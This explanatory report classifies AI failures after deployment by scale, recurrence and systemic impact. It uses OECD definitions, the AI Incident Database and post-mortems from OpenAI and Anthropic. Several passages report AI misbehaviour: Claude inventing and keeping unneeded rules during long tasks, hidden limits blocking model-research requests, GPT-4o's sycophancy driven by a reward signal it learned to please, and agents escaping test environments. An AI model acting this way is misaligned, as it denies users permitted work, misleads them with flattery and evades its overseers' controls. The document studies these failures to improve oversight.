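# Classifying AI failures after deployment by scale, recurrence and systemic impact

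## What makes a failure single, recurring or systemic

Companies test AI systems before release, but the tests cover only the failures that somebody thought to look for, and ordinary use reveals others. When a failure comes to light, someone has to decide whether it is a single event, one case of a recurring fault, or part of a breakdown across many systems and institutions. That decision determines which records investigators need, how they judge the harm and who has to act. The study of these questions, called AI incident governance, is young. The survey *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) points out that "AI incident" was still an "emerging term" in 2024.

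A single failure is one event, or one fault with a clear start and end, that investigators can trace to one system. For example, an online shop's chatbot might once refund a customer for boots worn for a year, although the shop accepts returns for only thirty days. A clerk then notices the mistake and corrects the account.

Over the next three months, forty shops report much the same problem to the company that sells the chatbot. Each time, the chatbot mistook the date of the customer's message for the date of purchase. The refunds went to different people on different days, and no shop knew about the others. The forty refunds form a recurring failure, meaning separate events that share a cause or mechanism, so that one remedy would address them all. Here, the remedy is to correct how the chatbot reads dates.

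A company's chatbot, an insurer's claims desk, an airline's booking service and a bank's help line might all run on the same large language model from an outside supplier. One night the supplier changes the model, and by noon all four are granting requests they should refuse. This is a systemic failure, meaning harm that arises from many systems failing together, influencing one another or adding up across a society. Engineers have a narrower term for this example, common-cause failure, which means that several systems fail at once because they share a component.

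Each level requires different records. The shop is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system, and it can resolve the boots case from its own log. The chatbot's seller is a provider, an organisation that makes a system or model available. To find out whether the error recurs, it has to search old logs for earlier instances, which is called a look-back review. For the noon breakdown, no company holds all the records. Sidhu and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty, saying that the signs of an incident are spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the developers who build on a model, and nobody sees all of them. Automated monitors don't solve this problem either. The survey cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

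The division of failures into single, recurring and systemic is a working scheme. Sidhu and colleagues found that the field has yet to develop a standardised classification of AI incidents.

### Reach, repetition and failing together

The scheme classifies a failure by how far it reaches, whether it repeats, and whether systems fail together. These can vary independently, although they increase together in the refund story. A tax office that sends out one faulty batch of assessments overnight may affect a million people through one fault in one system, which is a single failure on a very large scale. An assistant that gets the same person's calendar wrong every morning has a recurring failure that affects nobody else.

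Investigators need a test for whether two events belong to the same recurring failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) provides a usable one in its instructions for grouping incidents into failure modes, or distinct ways in which a system fails. Two incidents share a mode if the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both, and belong to different modes if preventing one would leave the other uncaught. The mechanism has to be concrete. Advice such as "be more careful" doesn't qualify, because more care would have helped with almost any two failures, so they would count as the same.

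The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws mainly on press reports, use a stricter test. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes "variants" as incidents that share the causes of a known incident, produce similar harms and involve the same AI systems. The two tests differ on the last condition. Suppose twenty of the forty shops had bought their chatbot from a rival company whose product misread dates in the same way. The database's editors would count two sets of variants, while the other test would count one failure mode, provided that the same date check would work in both products. The second answer seems more useful for preventing further refunds.

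A failure can also be both recurring and systemic. In March 2020, Stanford researchers reported that speech-recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft got on average 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems showed the disparity, which the researchers traced to their acoustic models. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) includes the finding in a set of 9,001 incidents. If better acoustic models would fix all five products, the failure is recurring. It is also systemic, because people encounter speech recognition in many places and small disadvantages add up across a society. An investigator who finds that a recurring failure is also systemic should keep both labels, because the remedy for the recurring fault still works.

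Severity is separate from whether a failure is single, recurring or systemic. One wrong command from a system that controls a dam could flood a town and still be a single failure. A chatbot that misspells a customer's name a million times has a recurring failure that few people would report. Allmendinger and colleagues record a real case of a single failure that did serious harm, though on a smaller scale than the dam example. In December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition.

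*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) also lists level of severity, scope, geographic scale and recurrence separately, among eleven dimensions of harm. The paper was written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments borrow. Its recurrence dimension distinguishes one-off harms from cumulative effects. None of the eleven covers whether several systems failed at the same time, which is how the noon breakdown differed from the forty refunds. A form based on the list could therefore describe the breakdown as severe, international and cumulative but leave out that difference.

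### The OECD's definitions

The same OECD report of May 2024 defines five terms. The basic one is the AI incident, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives its wording in full. An incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of at least one of four kinds:

- injury or other harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
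- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The other four terms vary the gravity of the harm and whether it has happened yet.

| Term | Has harm occurred? | What the term requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Yes | Any of the four kinds of harm |
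| Serious AI incident | Yes | A death, or serious harm of one of the four kinds; for infrastructure, the disruption must also be irreversible |
| AI disaster | Yes | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its own capacity to cope |
| AI hazard | Not yet | Something that could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Serious AI hazard | Not yet | Something that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

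The threshold for an incident is low. Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property, so one wrongly refunded pair of boots qualifies, at least on paper. The definition includes the words "series of events" and "one or more AI systems", so it covers all three levels, from the boots to the noon breakdown, without distinguishing them. They chose "series of events" on purpose, so that small incidents can add up to a serious one. They don't specify how many it takes, and they say each jurisdiction may judge seriousness for itself.

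Definitions differ most over near misses, events that almost caused harm. The OECD classes a near miss as a hazard. The AI Incident Database's editors accept a "near harm event" as an incident, and Paeth and colleagues give the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Legal definitions are narrower. The EU's "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has occurred, while California's "critical safety incident" also covers some events that only raise the risk of harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the OECD's incident and hazard definitions in a reporting form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

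### The counting problem

People who agree on what an incident is may still disagree on how many have occurred. Sidhu and colleagues list two questions among their open problems, when an incident begins and ends and whether a repeat counts as a new one. Anyone who wants to know whether failures are becoming more common needs to answer these questions first.

When harm builds slowly, it is hard to say when an incident began or ended. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty components entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm stopped, since the accusations left families in severe financial trouble and many children went into foster care. Editors could record one incident that spans years, which hides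 how many people suffered, or a separate incident for each family, which hides that they suffered from the same thing.

Even when the start date of a harm is known, the recorded date of the incident may be much later. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. Where they knew both dates, the date in the database was a median of 117 days after the start, and for a quarter of the incidents the gap exceeded 485 days. End dates are a bigger problem, because even their meaning can be unclear. The European Commission's draft reporting template has a field for an end date, but Sidhu and colleagues observe that it could mean the day the provider fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

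Some harms have no clear start or end date. In one AI Incident Database entry, YouTube's recommendation algorithm reportedly showed more content about election fraud to viewers who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but the effect on public debate may have been considerable. Continuing low-level harm across a large population is better thought of as an ongoing condition than as an incident, and counting events will never measure it well.

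Curators have had to make rules for counting repeated failures. Allmendinger and colleagues count one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits, investigations and recalls. They count separate occurrences of the same kind as separate incidents, and do the same when different companies cause the same harm. In doubtful cases, their instructions favour keeping records apart, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, while failing to merge them only leaves a duplicate. This is sensible, but it can hide systemic failures. The noon breakdown would probably be recorded as one incident for the insurer, one for the airline and one for the bank, with nothing to show that they were connected. The rule is not always followed, however, since the five companies' speech-recognition systems appear in the same data as one incident with five providers.

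Automatic collection can also count one failure more than once. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news stories about AI and groups them into incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. The monitor could therefore count a lawsuit filed a year after an accident as a second accident. This could affect the totals in the Allmendinger data, where 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents come from the monitor, after the researchers screened its events and merged duplicates.

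An entry in an incident database does not measure how much harm took place. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found twelve entries, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Some entries described one person, while others summarised a company's statement about its users. They add that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. A rise in recorded incidents could reflect an increase in any of the three.

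### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The word "systemic" causes confusion because the EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" specifically for the most capable general-purpose models (general-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build them into their products). A model can fall into this class based on its capabilities and reach, before anything has gone wrong. The classification creates duties, and Mengesha and colleagues note, for example, that providers of these models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while deployers do not have to.

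In finance, systemic risk is the danger that a whole system fails. For example, a bank defaults, its creditors take losses, lenders stop trusting one another, and sound businesses can't borrow. The risk depends on how the institutions rely on each other, or how many of them hold the same assets, so an ordinary bank can start the failure.

The noon breakdown is systemic in the financial sense, but the model involved need not have systemic risk in the EU's sense. A cheap, modest model could cause such a breakdown if enough firms relied on it. A model at the top of the EU's systemic-risk class can also produce a single failure, such as granting one wrong refund. A regulator who learns that an incident involved a "systemic-risk model" therefore knows something about the provider's legal duties but still has to determine the level of the failure.

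### Where deployment begins

"After deployment" has a clear meaning for a chatbot in a shop, but not for every AI system. Sidhu and colleagues use the phrase in its ordinary sense when they limit their discussion of monitoring to systems in production. The OECD's definition of an incident is wider and includes harm from development. Perset and Aranda mention a model whose training on proprietary material infringes copyright before the developer has released anything broadly.

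The difficult cases lie between testing and release. A laboratory may let its staff use a model for months before any customer sees it. The public would call that model unreleased, but employees rely on it for real work, and its mistakes have real effects. Tests of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, are even harder to classify. If a developer tests an agent with a live internet connection, the agent may fill in a form on a stranger's website, and the stranger has no way of knowing that it was a test. Agents can also escape their testing environments. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a blog post of 4 December 2026, refers to recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google did so.

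It can fairly be argued that failures in tests should not count as incidents, because testers try to provoke failures and the most careful laboratories would end up with the worst records. California's law makes a similar exception for deceptive behaviour in an evaluation that the developer designed to bring it out. Allmendinger and colleagues take the opposite view. They follow the EU's notion of a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority", and conclude that a provider which tests its own model before release is its deployer. Any harm from the test then counts like harm from any other use.

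The argument for exempting tests is much weaker once their effects reach beyond the test. Whether a system could affect people or property outside the experiment is probably a more useful boundary than its release date. By that standard, an agent deleting files in a sealed copy of a network is a test result, but an agent deleting them on somebody else's server is an incident, even if the developer never releases the agent.

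## Two faulty chatbot releases in 2025: GPT-4o and Claude

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post-mortem explaining why its chatbot had become worse while people were using it. OpenAI's covers a single update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Anthropic's covers several faults in the servers and software that run its Claude models. Both chatbots kept answering throughout, so the failures did not look like breakdowns.

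### One update to GPT-4o

OpenAI started releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, engineers tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

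The post-mortem does not give the share of users affected. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but that figure covers all users. It does not show how many people used the faulty version or how many were harmed by its answers.

The cause lay in training. OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made this worse because people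 sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and did not name sycophancy. The model did well on the company's fixed test sets. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with what a malicious user might do. The company launched the model despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

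The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model partly to earn. The test therefore could not show whether a good score meant that the model had become more helpful or better at pleasing people.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, which has a section against sycophancy. Outsiders also tried to find the cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the faulty version's system prompt and compared it with the prompt after the rollback. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday as a stopgap, so a difference between the two would not prove that the old prompt had caused the flattery. Outsiders also could not inspect the reward signals.

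The update was a single failure on a very large scale. Classifying it that way led directly to an effective remedy, since OpenAI could withdraw the update before it understood why it had gone wrong. The post-mortem describes the April model as "noticeably more sycophantic", however, which implies that earlier versions were sycophantic to some degree. Restoring the old version ended the sudden increase, but any milder flattery from before 24 April would have continued, and neither this classification nor a count of incidents would show it.

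OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected few people to notice.

### Three faults in Claude that looked like one

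Claude users began to complain of worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). It began investigating after the complaints became more frequent and persistent late in the month, and eventually found three unrelated faults.

| Fault | Start (2025) | Models | Known reach | End on Anthropic's own service |
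|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix began 4 September, complete by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No share published | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | No share published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

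The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs, which made the answers worse. The fault stayed small until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the worst hour came two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a person's follow-up messages to the same server. The fault was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' cloud services, affecting at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's and less than 0.0004% through Google's.

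The corruption fault came from a wrong setting, which occasionally made the model output tokens (the word fragments from which it builds text) that made no sense in context. A person who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.

The compiler bug was the hardest to find. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and draws at random from the likelier ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that on one type of chip the system sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some calculations used more precise numbers than others, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But it had been masking a deeper bug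 in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens quickly. Whether the new errors appeared depended on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's classification changed during the investigation. In a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had resolved two separate issues and was still monitoring Opus 4.1 for problems. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the models affected. Its post-mortem of 17 September listed three faults. Three is the right count under the failure-mode test, because no one specific check would have caught them all. For example, Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, which would catch a stray Thai greeting but not a misrouted request that produced a fluent, mediocre answer.

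Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. Many customers had no trouble, so the reports contradicted one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on the live service, and tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations.

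OpenAI's failure probably reached far more people, but it was much easier to fix. There was one obvious likely cause, a release that OpenAI had finished two days earlier, and withdrawing it worked. Anthropic had made three faulty changes, so it could withdraw one and still receive complaints about the other two, which could easily persuade an engineer that the withdrawn change had been harmless. The GPT-4o episode was over in about five days, while the faults in Claude lasted six weeks. People can also attribute a vague decline to other causes, and Anthropic had to deny that it lowers model quality when demand is high.

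### How a provider notices that something is wrong

Most large providers can read only a small fraction of their users' conversations, so they use several methods to detect failures. Sidhu and colleagues describe the automated methods as working in layers. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screen users' messages and the model's answers in real time. Slower, more expensive classifiers then examine the flagged conversations. Other monitors periodically search the accumulated logs for failures that real-time screening cannot catch.

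Real-time classifiers work best on content already defined as forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. An answer that praises a bad business plan breaks no such rule. Slower review allows more careful judgement and can correct false alarms, but it covers only flagged conversations, so it cannot recover cases that the classifiers missed. Periodic log analysis can reveal a pattern across thousands of harmless-looking conversations, but it comes late, and the analyst needs some idea of what to search for. Providers can make all three methods more sensitive, but people then have more alerts to check.

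In a comparison test, the provider gives two versions of a model the same questions, or releases the new version to a small group first, and looks for differences. This finds large changes in what the provider has chosen to measure, but the GPT-4o test measured the wrong thing. Comparing model versions would also have missed Claude's routing fault, because the model was the same and only the servers differed. Rare faults are hard to detect too, since at a rate of 0.8%, a sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about eight misrouted ones.

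A provider can track changes that build up over several releases with a drift measure, which follows one quantity over time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not find this especially alarming.

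Mentions of creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI split the count by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. It mentioned them nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Investigators then found that a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style usually gave higher scores to answers with creature words. During training, the use of these words had also spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and staff saw goblin mentions again when they tested it.

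This failure was mostly harmless, but it was recurring because several models picked up the same habit from a shared cause. The method would work equally well for flattery or bad medical advice if a provider could count them as easily as a word. A drift measure has two limits. Somebody has to choose what to measure, and nobody was tracking mentions of goblins until people remarked on them. The percentage also needs a baseline, because a very rare word may still be very rare after a 175% rise.

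User complaints are the only detection method here that does not require the provider to guess the fault in advance. They helped uncover the failures in both GPT-4o and Claude, but they are vague and sometimes contradictory. They are least dependable when people enjoy the fault. For example, users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release rated it well.

### How much the monitors miss

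Sidhu and colleagues cite a finding that customers or engineers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services. The figure comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7% of incidents. The AI services' monitors also had a higher rate of false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

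One explanation is that the services were young. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software, so the 38.3% is a poor guide to a mature service in late 2026. The other explanation, which is probably more relevant now, is "invalid inference", where the service runs without an error but returns a bad answer or applies its content filter wrongly. This occurred in 14.5% of the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, and users often had to report it. A typical monitor in the study raised an alert when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. Claude's misrouted requests returned answers, so such a monitor would have counted them as successes, even in the hour when misrouting reached 16%.

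*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), another, newer Microsoft study, reviewed 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. Monitors had detected 74% of them before customers reported a problem. The increase from 62% doesn't show that monitoring improved, because the earlier figure covers incidents of every severity and a wider range of services. The newer sample also consists mainly of failures that monitors detect easily. In about three-quarters of the incidents the server returned a plain error code, and only about five of the 156 involved invalid output from a badly configured model.

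Systems with several AI components have a worse version of the same problem. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies' own systems. Two researchers coded each report independently and identified 23 failure modes, which fall into five categories by where the failure began: retrieving documents, generating text, using tools, coordinating the steps or passing data between components. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but they had already been through two rounds of reconciling their differences.

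In 51% of the incidents, the system passed every health check while giving wrong output. Teams took an average of 4.2 days to discover these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job changed how a search tool encoded its documents but not how it encoded users' questions. The tool began to return irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers based on them for nine days, until a user complained.

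The average of 4.2 days is probably too low. Paul and Nandy included only incidents that had a documented cause and had either visibly affected users or triggered an alert, so their sample excludes silent failures that nobody noticed. The 53 company incidents came from a small number of organisations, so the 51% cannot be generalised to the whole industry. Paul and Nandy also tested a possible remedy, automatic checks on the quality of what one component passes to the next. The checks caught 73% of silent failures, but only on a single six-part test system into which the researchers had deliberately introduced faults.

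### Severity tiers made for outages

After a provider notices an incident, engineers usually assign it a severity tier, which determines how quickly people respond and who must be told. PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, publishes a typical set of tiers in its guide *Severity Levels*, with lower numbers for more urgent incidents.

| Tier | Typical meaning |
|---|---|
| SEV-1 | Critical failure affecting a large number of customers, or a security flaw that exposes their data |
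| SEV-2 | Critical failure that affects many customers' ability to use the product |
| SEV-3 | Partial loss of function for a minority of customers, or a problem that could grow into a SEV-2 |
| SEV-4 | Minor problem, such as a delay, that leaves the product usable |
| SEV-5 | Cosmetic fault |

The tiers combine loss of function with the number of customers affected. These two measures usually lead to the same tier in an outage, but they did not for the GPT-4o update, which went out across ChatGPT and removed no function. An engineer who looked at reach would choose SEV-1, and one who looked at function could defend SEV-5. Neither would be considering whether the model had encouraged somebody to do something dangerous, which mattered most. Public severity scales, by contrast, grade the harm to people.

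PagerDuty advises companies to make their definitions specific, usually by naming a percentage of users or accounts. A company could reasonably place Claude's routing fault in different tiers, depending on which percentage it used. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, and 30% of Claude Code users at least once.

Gradual change is even harder to classify, because a tier needs a threshold that an incident crosses at a particular moment. A model that becomes slightly more flattering with each release may never cross one, particularly if engineers compare each version only with the previous one. PagerDuty sensibly advises teams to assume the higher tier when in doubt and debate it afterwards. That helps engineers who know they have an incident, but in August 2025 Anthropic's engineers were still trying to find out whether they had one.

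An incident's tier can also depend on things that have little to do with harm. Microsoft's scale runs from 0, the worst, to 4, and Ranganathan and colleagues explain that engineers also use 2.5 for incidents with the same impact as a 2 that they resolve during business hours. The study left out the lower tiers to avoid minor events. If engineers tend to give bad answers a low tier because the service is still running, leaving out those tiers would also help explain why so few of the 156 incidents involved bad answers.

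Public status labels are even coarser. OpenAI used the label "Degraded performance" in its notice of 27 October, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). That label would fit slow answers as well as bad ones, so a customer cannot tell from it whether to distrust the answers already received. OpenAI labelled the higher error rates in *Elevated error rates for gpt-6 Luna API requests* (2026) a "Partial outage", which a customer can act on by switching to another model for the day.

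### The same difficulty in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic again faced complaints about one broad decline and again found three causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces them to changes in its programming tools:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before answering, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April.
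- On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, including a limit of 25 words between actions. Further tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

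Anthropic missed the bug in idle sessions during human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by its staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug difficult to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. The company's evaluations did not initially reproduce the reported problems, although it had promised more sensitive evaluations seven months earlier.

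The two Claude episodes had different causes, so they don't count as a recurring failure under the failure-mode test. A check on server routing would not have caught the bug in idle sessions, and checks for those two problems would not have applied to the lower reasoning setting, which was a deliberate choice. Both episodes were hard to detect, however, because changes with different start dates affected different groups of users, and their combined effect resembled random variation. Fixing that shared problem requires changes to the release process, which several of Anthropic's new measures make. The company now plans to release risky changes gradually and leave time to observe them, to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more staff use the same version as the public.

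Fortune (2026) reported that some users said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses, and that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Part of the problem is that the provider finds the fault, classifies it and writes the account of it, while customers have no logs to check it against. Anthropic's explanation is detailed and plausible, but outsiders largely have to take it on trust.

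A dispute later in the year made that trust harder to give. Users accused Claude of obstructing long machine-learning projects, and Anthropic's Edwin Arbus answered that the company had not trained it to sabotage work. *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, reports that Arbus did acknowledge hidden limits on some requests about language-model research. Anthropic had introduced them when it launched its Fable 5 model, to stop people from using it to build other AI models. The company withdrew the limits on 10 June, two days after introducing them, and said it would notify users in future when it blocked or redirected a request. No monitor would have raised an alarm about the limits, because the system was working as its designers intended.

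Arbus attributed other complaints to "over-caution". During a long task, Claude may invent extra rules for itself and keep following them after they are no longer useful. Anthropic found this in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its internal work, so it looks like a recurring failure. The company was working on a fix for future models but gave no date. In the meantime, it advised users to ask Claude to review the rules it had set itself and drop the ones it no longer needed.

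## The AI Incident Database: from news reports to severity scores

OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own records for the causes of the faults in GPT-4o and Claude. Outside researchers can't see those records, so most work from public accounts of AI failures. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, maintains one of the best-known collections, the AI Incident Database, with the help of volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that by about May 2026, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 submissions and anonymous contributors another 934. Most of these people had come across an article about a failure and passed it on. Human editors then decide which event, if any, the article describes.

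### How an arrest became Incident 72

In 2017 a Palestinian construction worker in an Israeli settlement in the West Bank posted a photograph of himself in front of a bulldozer on Facebook, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. The newspaper Haaretz broke the story, according to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”*.

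The database stores each article as a separately numbered report, and editors attach all reports about the same event to one incident, so heavy press coverage does not raise the incident count. Report 1301, for example, is one of several attached to Incident 72, the arrest.

Editors also use the labels "issue" and "variant". An issue is an alleged harm that has not yet happened or been detected. It is much like the OECD's "hazard", and Paeth and colleagues plan to align the two terms. A variant is a repeat of a known incident. If Facebook's software had mistranslated another man's greeting in the same way and police had arrested him too, the second arrest would be a variant of Incident 72.

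Editors don't seem to apply the variant label consistently. In September 2026 the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed a police officer in California and another in Kansas who had used Flock Safety's licence-plate readers to track women in their private lives. The causes, harms and system look the same, but the cases have separate entries, Incidents 1697 and 1690. Local news had covered the Kansas case in October 2022, almost four years earlier. Incident numbers follow the order of entry, so a rise in new entries can partly reflect old events.

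### Cases that the editors find ambiguous

Paeth and colleagues group their hardest cases under four headings: unclear timing, repetition, harm to society as a whole, and missing facts. A case may involve several.

The Dutch benefits scandal is hard to date because it had no clear beginning or end. Disinformation campaigns are also hard to date because they continue for years and change over time. The editors gave a faked video of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, its own entry because reporters had covered it in enough detail. They recorded some wider Russian campaigns as long-running incidents, each with many separate harms.

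Repeated failures are hard to record separately when reports lack the detail to tell them apart. One entry covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Separate entries would be better for studying causes, but press reports often describe such crashes only as a group. Chatbots and translation tools create the same problem on a larger scale, since even a small error rate can affect thousands of people.

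Harm to society may be impossible to find in any one person's experience. The editors accept such cases, including the YouTube recommendations about election fraud, but find them the hardest to analyse and compare. An incident record best suits a single failure. It can also describe a recurring or systemic failure, but only after somebody notices the pattern and writes it up as one story.

Almost every entry is missing facts. Editors rarely know how a system worked internally, how many people it harmed, or whether the harm would have happened without it. Nobody can recover some of these facts, because the logs may have been lost or never existed.

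### Classifying causes and harms

Researchers add their own labels to the incidents. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2023) illustrate it with Incident 72 in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*.

For Incident 72, an annotator first identifies the system's goal, which is clearly translation from the articles. The annotator then finds earlier incidents with the same goal, such as gender bias in Google Translate and a Chinese app that translated "Black foreigner" as a racial slur. These cases and general technical knowledge help the annotator infer the method, as does an article mentioning that Facebook had recently moved to neural networks. Finally, the annotator identifies the cause of failure, which Pittaras and McGregor give as limited training data and distributional bias, a skew in the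 training examples. Arabic has many dialects, and translation software had often been trained on too few examples of them.

Annotators mark each label as "known" or only "potential" and link it to the passages that support it. Pittaras and McGregor first applied the taxonomy to about 12% of the database, and the labels there were split about evenly between the two. Marking labels this way is an honest way to record informed guesses, provided that researchers who reuse the labels keep the marks.

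GMF covers why the translation went wrong but not why the police relied on it. Either a better translation model or an officer who read Arabic would have prevented the arrest, but a researcher who looked only at the technical causes would miss the second remedy.

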